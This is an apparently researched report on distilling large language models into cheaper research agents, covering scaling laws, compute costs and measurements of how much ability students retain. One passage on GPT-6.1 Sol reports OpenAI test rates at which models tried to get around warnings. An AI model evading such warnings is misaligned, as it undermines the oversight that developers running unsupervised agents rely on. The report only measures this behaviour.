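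Alibaba's Qwen3 team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6 percent on the same test, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 to reach 74.4 percent. But the teacher already had the ability the student was learning. Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute searching for strategies that work, while distillation copies strategies that have already been found.

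### A scaling law for distilled students

Those experiments tuned models that already had general abilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple and Oxford, deals with the more expensive case of training a student from scratch by matching probabilities. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, then fitted a formula for the student's loss:

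L<sub>S</sub> = L<sub>T</sub> + G × (A ÷ N<sub>S</sub><sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sub>S</sub><sup>β</sup>)<sup>γ</sup>

G = L<sub>T</sub><sup>−c₀</sup> × [1 + (L<sub>T</sub> ÷ (d × L<sub>direct</sub>))<sup>1/f</sup>]<sup>−c₁ × f</sup>

The variables are:

- L<sub>S</sub> and L<sub>T</sub>, the losses of the student and the teacher on ordinary text
- N<sub>S</sub>, the number of parameters in the student
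- D<sub>S</sub>, the number of tokens used for distillation
- L<sub>direct</sub>, the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens

The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term of the first equation is the gap between student and teacher. The part in brackets has the form of an ordinary scaling law, so the gap shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more text. G makes the gap grow as the teacher improves, and the rate of growth changes once the teacher is good enough relative to what the student could have achieved alone. The teacher's size and training data do not appear because, in these experiments, they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent.

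To decide whether to distill at all, a developer also needs the cost. Using the rules of thumb for compute and ignoring attention, with N<sub>T</sub> and D<sub>T</sub> for the teacher's parameters and training tokens, it is

compute ≈ 6 × N<sub>S</sub> × D<sub>S</sub> + 2 × N<sub>T</sub> × D<sub>S</sub> + 6 × N<sub>T</sub> × D<sub>T</sub>

The three terms are for training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher.

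A developer that wants one student and has no teacher needs compute for all three terms. Busbridge and colleagues found that in this case, training the student directly always gives a better model for the same compute. With a 100-billion-parameter teacher, a 10-billion-parameter student and 10<sup>13</sup> tokens for each, the total is 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is enough compute to train the student directly on 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens, fourteen times as many.

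Distillation can be the better choice if the teacher already exists or if its compute is divided among many students. Ten students of that size, all trained on one stored set of the teacher's outputs, would each account for 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Each student here is a distinct model, so a million instances of one student count as one. A developer choosing between large and small research instances normally has the teacher already, since it is the large model they would otherwise run.

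Even then, direct training eventually catches up with distillation as the compute for the student increases. Busbridge and colleagues found that this takes more compute for larger students, so distillation helps them over a wider range of compute. The study measured loss on web text, so its results do not show how well the students reason or use tools.

The paper notes that distillation from scratch has produced better models than ordinary training in the Gemma, Minitron and AFM families, but it also cites a 2024 study that found the opposite.

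### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In the fitted formula, a better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. Past some point, the increase outweighs the decrease and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the divergence between teacher and student grew steadily as the teacher improved, which suggests that the student had increasing trouble imitating it.

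Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* that, for models under 3 billion parameters, the best teacher's size was a fixed multiple of the student's. They used this rule to train a 7-billion-parameter student. Busbridge and colleagues regard this as a special case of their own finding that the teacher's loss matters rather than its size.

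In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) asked whether distillation from scratch needs a strong teacher. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes and six amounts of training text. They then used each teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, with a loss that combined the teacher's probabilities with the actual next token. The table gives the student's average improvement on 15 benchmarks, compared with ordinary training, for some of the teachers.

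| Teacher's parameters | Teacher trained on 30 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | +1.3% | +0.7% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | +1.4% | +1.9% | +4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | +2.6% | +3.3% | +3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | +4.3% | +3.2% | +2.8% |

Training the largest teacher for longer made it a better model but less useful for teaching. Students did best with the largest teacher after little training, or with a teacher of their own size after a lot of training. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random starting point gave a 1.5 percent gain.

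All these gains are small. The benchmark scores average about 40 percent, so a 4.3 percent improvement is less than two percentage points, and the differences between good teachers are fractions of a point. Lu and Liu also tried six mixtures of the two losses for each teacher and reported the one that did best on the benchmarks, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

They disagree with Busbridge and colleagues about the teacher's loss. It predicted how well the student would do on text like its training data, but not on other kinds of text, where some smaller teachers with higher losses taught better than larger ones.

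In on-policy distillation, too, a larger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, paired Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as teachers and students in every combination and trained the students on mathematics problems. The 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 77.7 to 87.3 percent as its teachers got larger. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but only 39.0 percent with a 7-billion one and 37.7 percent with a 14-billion one. Gains from a larger teacher mostly stopped once the teacher was about as large as the student. Thinking Machines Lab also found that an 8-billion-parameter teacher worked slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter one for its 8-billion-parameter student.

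Bao and colleagues ran each pair only once, so a difference of a point or two could be noise. But under their fitted law, when a small teacher trains two students larger than itself, a student with ten times the parameters of the other makes about half as many errors.

Bao and colleagues also found that in the runs where accuracy fell late in training, the teacher's scores for the student kept rising. Thinking Machines Lab had called this kind of score "unhackable" because a student can only improve it by doing what the teacher considers likely, but what the teacher considers likely is not always correct.

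These results suggest that a developer distilling a 100-billion-parameter teacher into a 10-billion-parameter student might get an equal or better student from a teacher of intermediate size, which would also take less compute to run. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used much smaller models.

### Overtraining as the alternative

A developer can also improve a small model without a teacher by overtraining it. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 for each parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule.

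Distillation takes more compute per token than ordinary training because the teacher also has to process every token the student trains on. With a teacher r times the student's size, each token takes 1 + r ÷ 3 times the compute. At r = 10 that is 4.3 times, so distillation has to improve the student more than ordinary training on 4.3 times as much text would. At r = 100 it is 34 times. *Distillation Scaling Laws* describes a threshold that affects whether this extra compute is worthwhile. A teacher's probabilities are worth more than extra text when the student has seen little text, but the advantage disappears once it has seen enough.

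The Train-to-Test scaling laws of Roberts and colleagues show how well overtraining alone can do when the developer also plans for many attempts. They set a limit on each kind of compute:

- 6 × N × D ≤ the training budget
- 2 × N × k ≤ the inference budget for each token position

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts at each problem. With the same budgets, a smaller model can be trained on more text and make more attempts. The method searches for the combination of N, D and k that gives the highest chance of at least one correct attempt.

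Roberts and colleagues studied 106 models, all under a billion parameters. They took 85 from an earlier study and trained the other 21 themselves on much more text than usual. They then compared models under equal budgets, with enough inference compute for one attempt by a billion-parameter model or 27 attempts by a 37-million-parameter model. The largest training budget, 2.56 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, was enough to train the 37-million-parameter model on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter.

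The best overtrained model outscored the best conventionally trained model on all eight tasks. In a simple reasoning test, the overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, solved 57.9 percent of problems, while the conventional one, with 901 million, solved 18.4 percent. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the scores were 0.14 and 0.07 percent, too low to mean much. The advantage also remained after further tuning on three of the tasks, though the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat.

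Two features of the design favor small models. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute. The compute formula also leaves out attention, which takes a larger share of the total in small models when texts are long.

Roberts and colleagues ran their experiments at small scale but extend their forecasts to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training, about 400,000 times their largest run. They leave tests at larger scales to future work. None of their tasks involves long chains of actions, and none of their models was distilled from a teacher. Their study therefore leaves open the more important question of whether an overtrained model of 10 billion parameters would beat a distilled one on long tasks.

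### When a student repays its cost

The rules of thumb give a rough estimate of how long a student has to run before it saves the compute that went into making it. Take a 100-billion-parameter teacher that already exists and a 10-billion-parameter student that trains from scratch on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens:

- Running the teacher over the text takes 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
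- Training the student takes 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.
- The total is 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The student uses 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per token and the teacher uses 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>, so each token generated by the student instead of the teacher saves 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. Producing the student took 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so it has to generate about 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens to save that much compute. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces about 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> tokens a year, so this takes some 9,000 agent-years, or a little over three days with a million instances and about 90 years with a hundred.

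An intermediate teacher with 20 billion parameters would take 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to run over the same text, reducing the total to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the developer first had to train that teacher on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, the total would be 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, still slightly less than with the large teacher.

So far the calculation assumes that a student token does as much work as a teacher token. If it does only a fraction q as much, the student needs more tokens to do the same work, and replacing each unit of the teacher's work saves less compute. The table assumes no loss from crowding (λ = 1).

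| Retained share q | Compute saved per teacher token replaced | Student agent-years to repay 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP | about 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP | about 21,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP | about 82,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | never |

Tuning an existing small model takes far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek used around 4 billion tokens to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller ones. If the 100-billion-parameter teacher writes 10 billion tokens, generating them takes 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and training the student on them takes 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A student that gets as much done per token as the teacher saves the combined compute after 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> tokens, or about nine agent-years.

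This estimate leaves out the compute used to train the existing small model. If the developer had to train that model on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens first, the student would need to run for about 2,100 agent-years to save as much compute as its training used. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment falls near the low end. Its initial tuning and on-policy stage together used about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, including the teacher's share. If the student replaced a 32-billion-parameter model token for token, it would save that much compute in about 18 agent-years.

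A company that expects to run thousands of research agents for months can therefore treat making the student as a minor expense, particularly if it starts from an existing small model. The table shows that the retained share matters much more.

### Learning from a rival's model

Some developers avoid the cost of training a teacher by using a competitor's model. They usually get only its text, so they can train on answers, reasoning traces and recorded trajectories but can't match probabilities. Epoch AI points out that calling this distillation stretches the word, which originally meant matching the full probabilities.

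Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each was about 10,000 tokens long, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, they would total around 100 billion tokens. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the last stage of a model's training. The price isn't much of an obstacle. At \$30 per million output tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-5.5, 10 billion tokens would cost \$300,000.

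In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that learning from a rival's outputs can make a developer's compute go several times further across a broad range of abilities, but probably not the ten times needed to make up for such a gap.

The evidence for this is patchy. The smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1 matched the mathematics scores of models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, but on a test of graduate-level science questions the saving was only severalfold. Olmo 3, a family of open models, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers used distillation as one step among several, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its own larger ones, probably have several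 times fewer parameters, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But a vote between two chat answers is a weak test of research ability, and Epoch AI notes that the small models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, often those that depend on recalling facts.

Distillation saves more for a developer that wants one narrow ability, as the mathematics result suggests, than for one that wants a general research assistant. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. It also doubts that copying text alone can produce a model that reasons well in many environments. That usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so the developer still has to build the environments and pay for the trial and error. The company that owns the teacher can also keep its best model for itself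 or for selected customers, leaving rivals to learn from an older one.

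## How much research ability a distilled model keeps

A developer that runs thousands of research agents for months soon saves as much compute by using a student model as it used to make one. Whether the students do more research than a smaller number of teachers depends mainly on q, the share of the teacher's research ability that the student keeps. Developers can't work out q from a model's size or loss, so they have to measure it by running teacher and student on the same work.

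### Measuring the retained share

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, define an agent's competence as its expected score on a set of tasks, given an environment and a fixed budget of resources. That leads directly to a way of measuring q:

q = student's average score ÷ teacher's average score

The teacher and student need the same tasks, tools, scoring rule and limits on time or steps. Luo and colleagues apply their definition to the whole agent, which includes the model, any notes and tools it can call up, and the harness, the program that passes text to the model, runs its commands and controls when it retries. A harness that suits the teacher can make a capable student look useless. Their scoring rule may reward efficiency as well as success. For q, it should reward only success, because r already accounts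 for the student's lower compute and rewarding efficiency would count that saving twice.

A ratio of scores makes sense only if a score of zero means no ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25 percent on average. If a student scores 40 percent and its teacher 85, the raw ratio is 0.47. But the student is only 15 points above guessing and the teacher is 60 points above it, so the ratio corrected for guessing is 0.25.

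Averaging over tasks causes more trouble, because it can hide differences between them. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) had nine models write sets of logical rules, called theories, for answering questions about computer-drawn shapes, photographs, or videos of colliding objects. In some settings the model could also read theories that people had written for the other kinds of image. Two of the nine, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash, illustrate the problem with averages. They come from the same family, though they are not necessarily teacher and student. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each model's theory answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

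| Images | Theories supplied as examples | V4 Pro | V4 Flash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | None | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Drawings | Photographs | 100 | 98.0 | 0.98 |
| Photographs | None | 92.8 | 85.0 | 0.92 |
| Photographs | Drawings | 96.2 | 27.5 | 0.29 |
| Videos | None | 92.7 | 58.3 | 0.63 |
| Videos | Drawings | 95.2 | 86.3 | 0.91 |
| Videos | Photographs | 94.7 | 11.0 | 0.12 |
| Videos | Both | 95.2 | 0 | 0 |

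Across the eight settings, Flash averages 58 percent and Pro 96, a ratio of 0.61. With r = 10 and λ = 0.5, a developer who used that ratio would conclude that a population of Flash instances produces 1.9 times as much as the Pro instances it replaces. But in the last setting, none of Flash's three runs produced a theory that answered anything correctly, so extra instances might add nothing there. The ratio also depends on which settings the tester included, and would be 0.85 without those that supply examples.

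A distilled model trains on its teacher's answers to particular kinds of problems, so a benchmark made of the same kinds will tend to give a higher q than unfamiliar work would.

### Reasoning

DeepSeek's distilled versions of its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, were an early sign that the share of ability a distilled model keeps varies even among reasoning tasks. In Epoch AI's comparison, they saved far more compute in mathematics than on graduate-level science questions.

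Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, tested distilled models on problems both like and unlike their training data. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025), attempted 3,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from several articles. It wrote and ran short programs or searched the web to solve them. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the successful attempts. They then tested these models on new problems from the same collections and on two benchmarks not used in training: Omni-MATH, whose problems are graded by difficulty, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that need several facts.

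The table gives the q of four students, calculated from their accuracy and the teacher's.

| Student | MATH | Omni-MATH, levels 1–3 | Omni-MATH, levels 4–5 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

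In mathematics, q fell only a little on unfamiliar problems that were easy, but a lot on harder ones. For all eight students, q fell by at least a quarter between the easier and harder Omni-MATH levels, and on the harder levels the two students with 1 billion parameters kept less than a tenth of the teacher's accuracy. For questions that need searching, however, q fell for all eight students on the unfamiliar benchmark. That benchmark was also harder for the teacher, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole reason.

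Size alone doesn't predict the results either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept less of the teacher's mathematical ability than a Qwen model about a fifth of its size, but more of the teacher's ability to answer questions by searching. A developer choosing a student would have to test several on the kind of work the student will do.

If ten students ran on the compute of one teacher and λ were 0.5, each would need a q above 0.32. The 4-billion-parameter student exceeds that on every test in the table, and the 0.6-billion-parameter student does so on every test except hard mathematics. Research problems are presumably closer to the hard end of these tests, and in many cases well beyond it, since the middle-level Omni-MATH problems, of which the teacher solves 60 percent, already have known solutions.

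### Knowledge, and how far search restores it

A model stores facts in its parameters, so a student a twentieth of its teacher's size holds fewer of them. An agent with a search tool can look up a missing fact, but only if it detects that the fact is missing. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Search, Do not Guess* that small models often fail to detect this.

A 32-billion-parameter teacher from Alibaba's Qwen3 family answered questions drawn from 18,000 in HotpotQA's training set. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student then trained on the recordings that ended in a good enough answer. On 500 new questions, the student scored 47.9, up from 42.3 before distillation, and the teacher scored 60.3. The score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Although the student knew less than the teacher, it searched less, averaging 1.9 searches per question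 against the teacher's 3.0. The researchers read through the student's failures and attributed them mainly to too few searches and invented answers.

The teacher sometimes skipped a search because it had memorized the fact, and a student trained on recordings of this learned to skip the search without having memorized the fact. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the student only on recordings in which the teacher looked everything up, an approach they call the Always-Search Policy.

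| Benchmark | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | q | Student, always searching | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 73.1 | 53.2 | 0.73 | 70.6 | 0.97 |
| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 47.9 | 0.79 | 57.6 | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 69.9 | 44.1 | 0.63 | 58.5 | 0.84 |
| Frames | 36.6 | 16.7 | 0.46 | 25.2 | 0.69 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 21.0 | 10.1 | 0.48 | 10.0 | 0.48 |

On the first two benchmarks the student nearly caught up. With 500 questions, chance can move a HotpotQA score by about two points either way, so 57.6 and 60.3 are hard to tell apart. On the last two benchmarks, which need longer and less predictable searching, the student stayed well behind, and the new training made no difference on BrowseComp-Plus. The claim in the paper's abstract that results are on a par with large models across benchmarks is true only of the easier ones.

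In a separate experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues picked 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly and gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model the documents the teacher had found. The model answered 74.7 percent of the questions correctly. The teacher's own score on them is 100 percent by definition, so this corresponds to a q of about 0.75. The 74.7 percent isn't the student's score after it learned to search, and it isn't comparable with the 47.9, which comes from questions that weren't selected this way.

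The experiment shows that a small model can usually find the answer in good evidence, though it still got a quarter of the questions wrong when the teacher had done all the searching. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models lack retrieval ability more than reasoning ability, but the two are hard to separate because deciding what to search for next based on the last results also takes reasoning.

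A student also has to spend more of its effort on searching than a larger model would. Liu and colleagues estimated how confident each model was about each of its search queries, then made it answer the ones it was most confident about from memory. When the teacher did this for 10 percent of its queries, its score dropped by 0.6 points. The student lost 4.8 points at 5 percent and 15 at 10 percent. A larger model can save tokens by relying on what it knows, but this student has to look up nearly everything, which lowers r.

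Search can recover written facts that a query can find, but a researcher needs some background knowledge to know what to search for. For example, a researcher must already know about an artifact in another field to recognize that an odd result resembles it. None of these benchmarks tests that kind of knowledge.

### Long tasks

Cao and colleagues study a failure they call stagnation, in which an agent keeps repeating an approach that has already failed. In one example, a student model searching the web for a fact repeated almost the same query turn after turn, though none had found it. On the same question, the teacher changed its queries based on the results.

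The stagnation measure compares the reasoning and action in each turn with every earlier turn in the same run and records the highest similarity, from 0 to 1. The student models repeated themselves more than the teacher did, and the difference grew as the students got smaller and the runs got longer. Some students came close to 0.9, meaning a turn was nearly a copy of an earlier one. Two other measures, one based on similarity of meaning and one on another model's judgment, agreed closely with the first. The students stagnated even on problems from their own training data, so unfamiliar problems can't be the main cause.

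Small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a student 97 percent, and neither can recover from a mistake. The teacher finishes a 10-step task 90 percent of the time and the student 74 percent, so q, the student's success rate divided by the teacher's, is 0.82. Over 100 steps the teacher finishes 37 percent of the time and the student 5 percent, and q drops to 0.13. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so q should fall more slowly than this, though a student that stagnates no longer recovers.

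Cao and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the distilled student attempt the training problems, then trained it to prefer the teacher's attempts to its own. They trained this preference more strongly the more the student had repeated itself compared with the teacher, and more strongly still if the student's answer was wrong. One round of this raised q on hard mathematics from 0.66 to 0.77 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.38 to 0.47 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. On HotpotQA the larger model scored 70.8 percent, compared with the teacher's 71.0. Averaged over all eight students, runs took 12 percent fewer turns and 21 percent fewer tokens, so r improved along with q. A cruder fix, which makes recently used words less likely as the model writes, gave no real improvement and made results worse at stronger settings.

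Cao and colleagues stopped every run after 10 turns, and the average run lasted about 4, whereas the agent in the detector experiment worked for days. A student with a q of 0.9 over 4 turns could have a much lower q over several hundred. The trend in the stagnation scores suggests this, but the runs were too short to show how much lower q would be.

### Writing a formal theory

The experiment with logical rules resembles research more than question answering does, because the model has to build a theory that explains a body of data and also holds up on new data. Each model started with an empty file and 100 example questions, with the contents of each image already described as logical facts. It could write rules, run a solver that applied them to an example, read the result and revise. After at most an hour, the researchers tested the final theory on 200 questions the model had never seen.

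Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 92.7 and 100 percent on all three kinds of image. On photographs they beat a theory written by people, which was correct on 77.5 percent of the questions. Sonnet did about as well as Opus, though outside estimates put it at less than half the size, but Sonnet's scores were already so close to perfect that a larger model had little room to do better.

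The five smaller models failed in several different ways:

- Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters scored 85 percent on photographs, level with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On drawings its best run reached 100 percent, but the average was 42. When it had example theories for the videos, it listed the operations it would need to cover and never wrote a rule.
- Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters kept revising, but in 12 of 19 runs it never produced a file that the solver could read.
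- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sent its commands in a form that the harness rejected in 17 of 24 runs.
- The larger gpt-oss-120b ended every session after one or two commands and scored zero in every setting.

Higuera Ruiz and colleagues place the boundary at about 27 billion parameters, but they note that size isn't the only factor. The 120-billion-parameter model did worse than one less than a quarter of its size. Two of these failures look like a poor fit between model and harness, which a developer could perhaps fix with a little training on the right command format. A model that can't write valid rules after an hour of trying has a more serious weakness.

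GPT-5, a larger model, also had trouble with the harness. It scored 41.8 percent on photographs, mostly because its theory left many of the questions unanswered. It scored 50.2 percent when the researchers had it write the whole theory in a single attempt, without the tools. Any q calculated with GPT-5 as the teacher would therefore depend on the harness as much as on the student.

Runs that end near either 100 percent or zero are less of a problem if the solver can tell them apart and the developer has the budget for several attempts. They would be a bigger problem in work that no solver can check.

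### Written notes instead of training

A teacher model can also pass on methods by writing them down, without any training of the student. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems from four tasks and write a short note for each problem on the method and when to use it. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then received a list of the situations in which the notes applied, picked the notes that seemed relevant, and answered with their full text in its prompt.

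The notes helped on two of the four tasks. Haiku's accuracy at counting the pieces that result from cutting up a shape rose from 0.587 to 0.707, while Opus scored 0.820. Its accuracy at matching the columns of two tables whose headings don't correspond rose from 0.498 to 0.675, while Opus scored 0.797. Ozdayi and Wadhwa describe these gains as recovering 52 and 59 percent of the gap between the two models. Unlike q, this measure leaves out what the student could already do.

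On the other two tasks, a word-grouping puzzle and competition mathematics, the notes recovered nothing. Ozdayi and Wadhwa explain the difference by looking at which notes Haiku used. In the column task, Haiku on its own returned an average of 2.2 matches, while the right answers averaged 3.2. With the notes it returned 3.2, so they supplied a step it had been leaving out. In the word puzzle, the note Haiku chose most often recommended a check it was already making in 87 percent of its answers. The mathematics notes contained techniques that were new to Haiku but so specific that it chose none of them in 75 percent of runs.

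The notes also made Haiku more expensive to run, because it had to read the list, choose, and then read what it had chosen. Taking r as the ratio of Anthropic's list prices for the two models' work on each problem, with Opus working without notes, the results come out as follows:

| Task | q without notes | q with notes | r without notes | r with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting shapes | 0.72 | 0.86 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
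| Matching columns | 0.62 | 0.85 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Word groups | 0.74 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.59 | 0.58 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

At λ = 0.5, using the notes lowers Haiku's test value, q × r<sup>λ</sup>, from 1.8 to 1.3 for matching columns, even though Haiku gets many more answers right. For cutting shapes, the value falls from 1.7 to 1.5. A developer that only wants as many correct answers as possible, and can recognize them, would do better to run more instances without the notes. The notes become worthwhile when wrong answers do serious harm or when additional workers add very little, which for matching columns means a λ below about 0.25.

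Shortening the notes might lower the cost, but it can also reduce the gain. When Opus removed 30 percent of the notes, mostly as duplicates, Haiku's average gain fell from 0.071 to 0.039. Haiku seems to have benefited from reading the same advice several times, with examples.

All four tasks require only a single answer, so written guidance may work differently over a long project. The logical-rules experiment gives some reason for caution. The example theories changed the three best models' scores by at most 3.4 points, but with the same examples V4 Flash fell from 85 to 27.5 percent on photographs.

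### Whether students copy only the style

An older objection to distillation is that a student model copies the teacher's style but gains little of its ability. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' output competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models closed little or none of the gap on more targeted tests, except on the kinds of task that their training data covered well.

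Later results do not fit the strong form of this objection. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, a 4-billion-parameter student improved from 57.8 to 73.6 percent on the easier set of unfamiliar mathematics problems and from 23.0 to 39.4 percent on the harder set. Copying the teacher's style can't explain these gains, because it would not make the answers correct. Liu and colleagues trained their student only on HotpotQA questions, but it improved on Frames and Bamboogle too. The recent experiments also use better training material than the early ones. Students see the teacher's reasoning and tool use as well as its answers, and developers discard failed attempts.

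But the objection still partly holds for hard problems. On the harder Omni-MATH levels, ordinary distillation lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 14.6 to 12.6 percent and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 15.2 to 14.8. Both had improved on easier problems, so the training had taught them something, but it didn't help at the level where the teacher was most ahead. The students that skipped searches are an even clearer case of imitation, because they copied the behavior of a model that remembers the answer when they didn't remember it themselves.

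### GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

The most favorable recent evidence for cheap models comes from commercial releases. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs a fifth as much per token as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the cheaper model nearly matches Astra on coding, computer use and professional work, though this is the company's claim about its own product. The comparison is also evidence about cheap and expensive models in general, and not necessarily about distillation.

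Independent measurements mostly support OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put Sol one point below Astra on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests. Sol cost \$0.72 per task and Astra \$3.26, a ratio of 4.5. This ratio is a better guide to r than the price per token because it accounts for any extra tokens Sol uses, though it still includes OpenAI's margins. On the firm's index for coding agents, Sol scored two points below Astra at maximum effort. One setting lower, it scored one point above Astra for less than 15 percent of the cost. Sol did worse at coding with more thinking, so a comparison at maximum effort would understate both q and r.

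According to OpenAI figures reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol more than doubled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific tasks, but still trailed Astra, which scored 68.1 percent. Sol cost \$5.47 per task, compared with \$23.80 for Astra.

A model that scores close to Astra on the Artificial Analysis index isn't necessarily as good at science. The programmer Simon Willison noted that when Astra came out in early September, it scored 61 points on the index, the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But on a benchmark of scientific workflows, Astra scored 64.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4 percent, according to OpenAI's launch figures, reported by The Next Web (2026). As a share of Astra's score, GPT-5.6 Sol's was 1 on the index and 0.35 on the science benchmark. By the end of September, version 4.3.2 of the index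 put Astra about six points ahead.

If r is 4.5 and λ is 0.5, GPT-6.1 Sol would have to keep a little under half of Astra's research output to be the better choice. If λ is 0.25, it would have to keep about 69%. It almost certainly keeps enough in coding, but no one can tell from an index whether it does in research as a whole.

Unsupervised work also needs a model that stays within its instructions, and Sol does this somewhat less reliably than Astra. In OpenAI's tests, which Digital Trends also reports, Sol tried to get around warnings in 23.5 percent of cases, compared with 17.4 percent for Astra and 64.4 percent for the previous Sol. A developer running five times as many instances would have to catch more of these attempts.

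### Choosing problems and judging results

In every experiment described here, people chose the task, and the researchers could check the answer. No model had to choose a research question or decide whether a finding was worth reporting. The results on stagnation are the closest evidence on these skills, since dropping an approach that isn't working is part of choosing what to work on. They suggest that small students are worse at this than their teacher, and that the gap widens as the students get smaller.

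For the larger decisions, q is hard even to define. If the teacher's output is close to zero, we can learn almost nothing about the student from the ratio. In the detector experiment and its companion, a model much more capable than any of the students above chose its own direction, and both papers got poor grades.

A more useful test might use research proposals instead of finished papers. A developer could collect proposals from projects that ended after the models' training data was gathered, then have the teacher and the student predict which of the same proposals had worked out. The developer would already know the outcomes and could calculate q from how far each model beat guessing. This would still only test how well the models choose among other people's ideas, which is easier than coming up with a good one.

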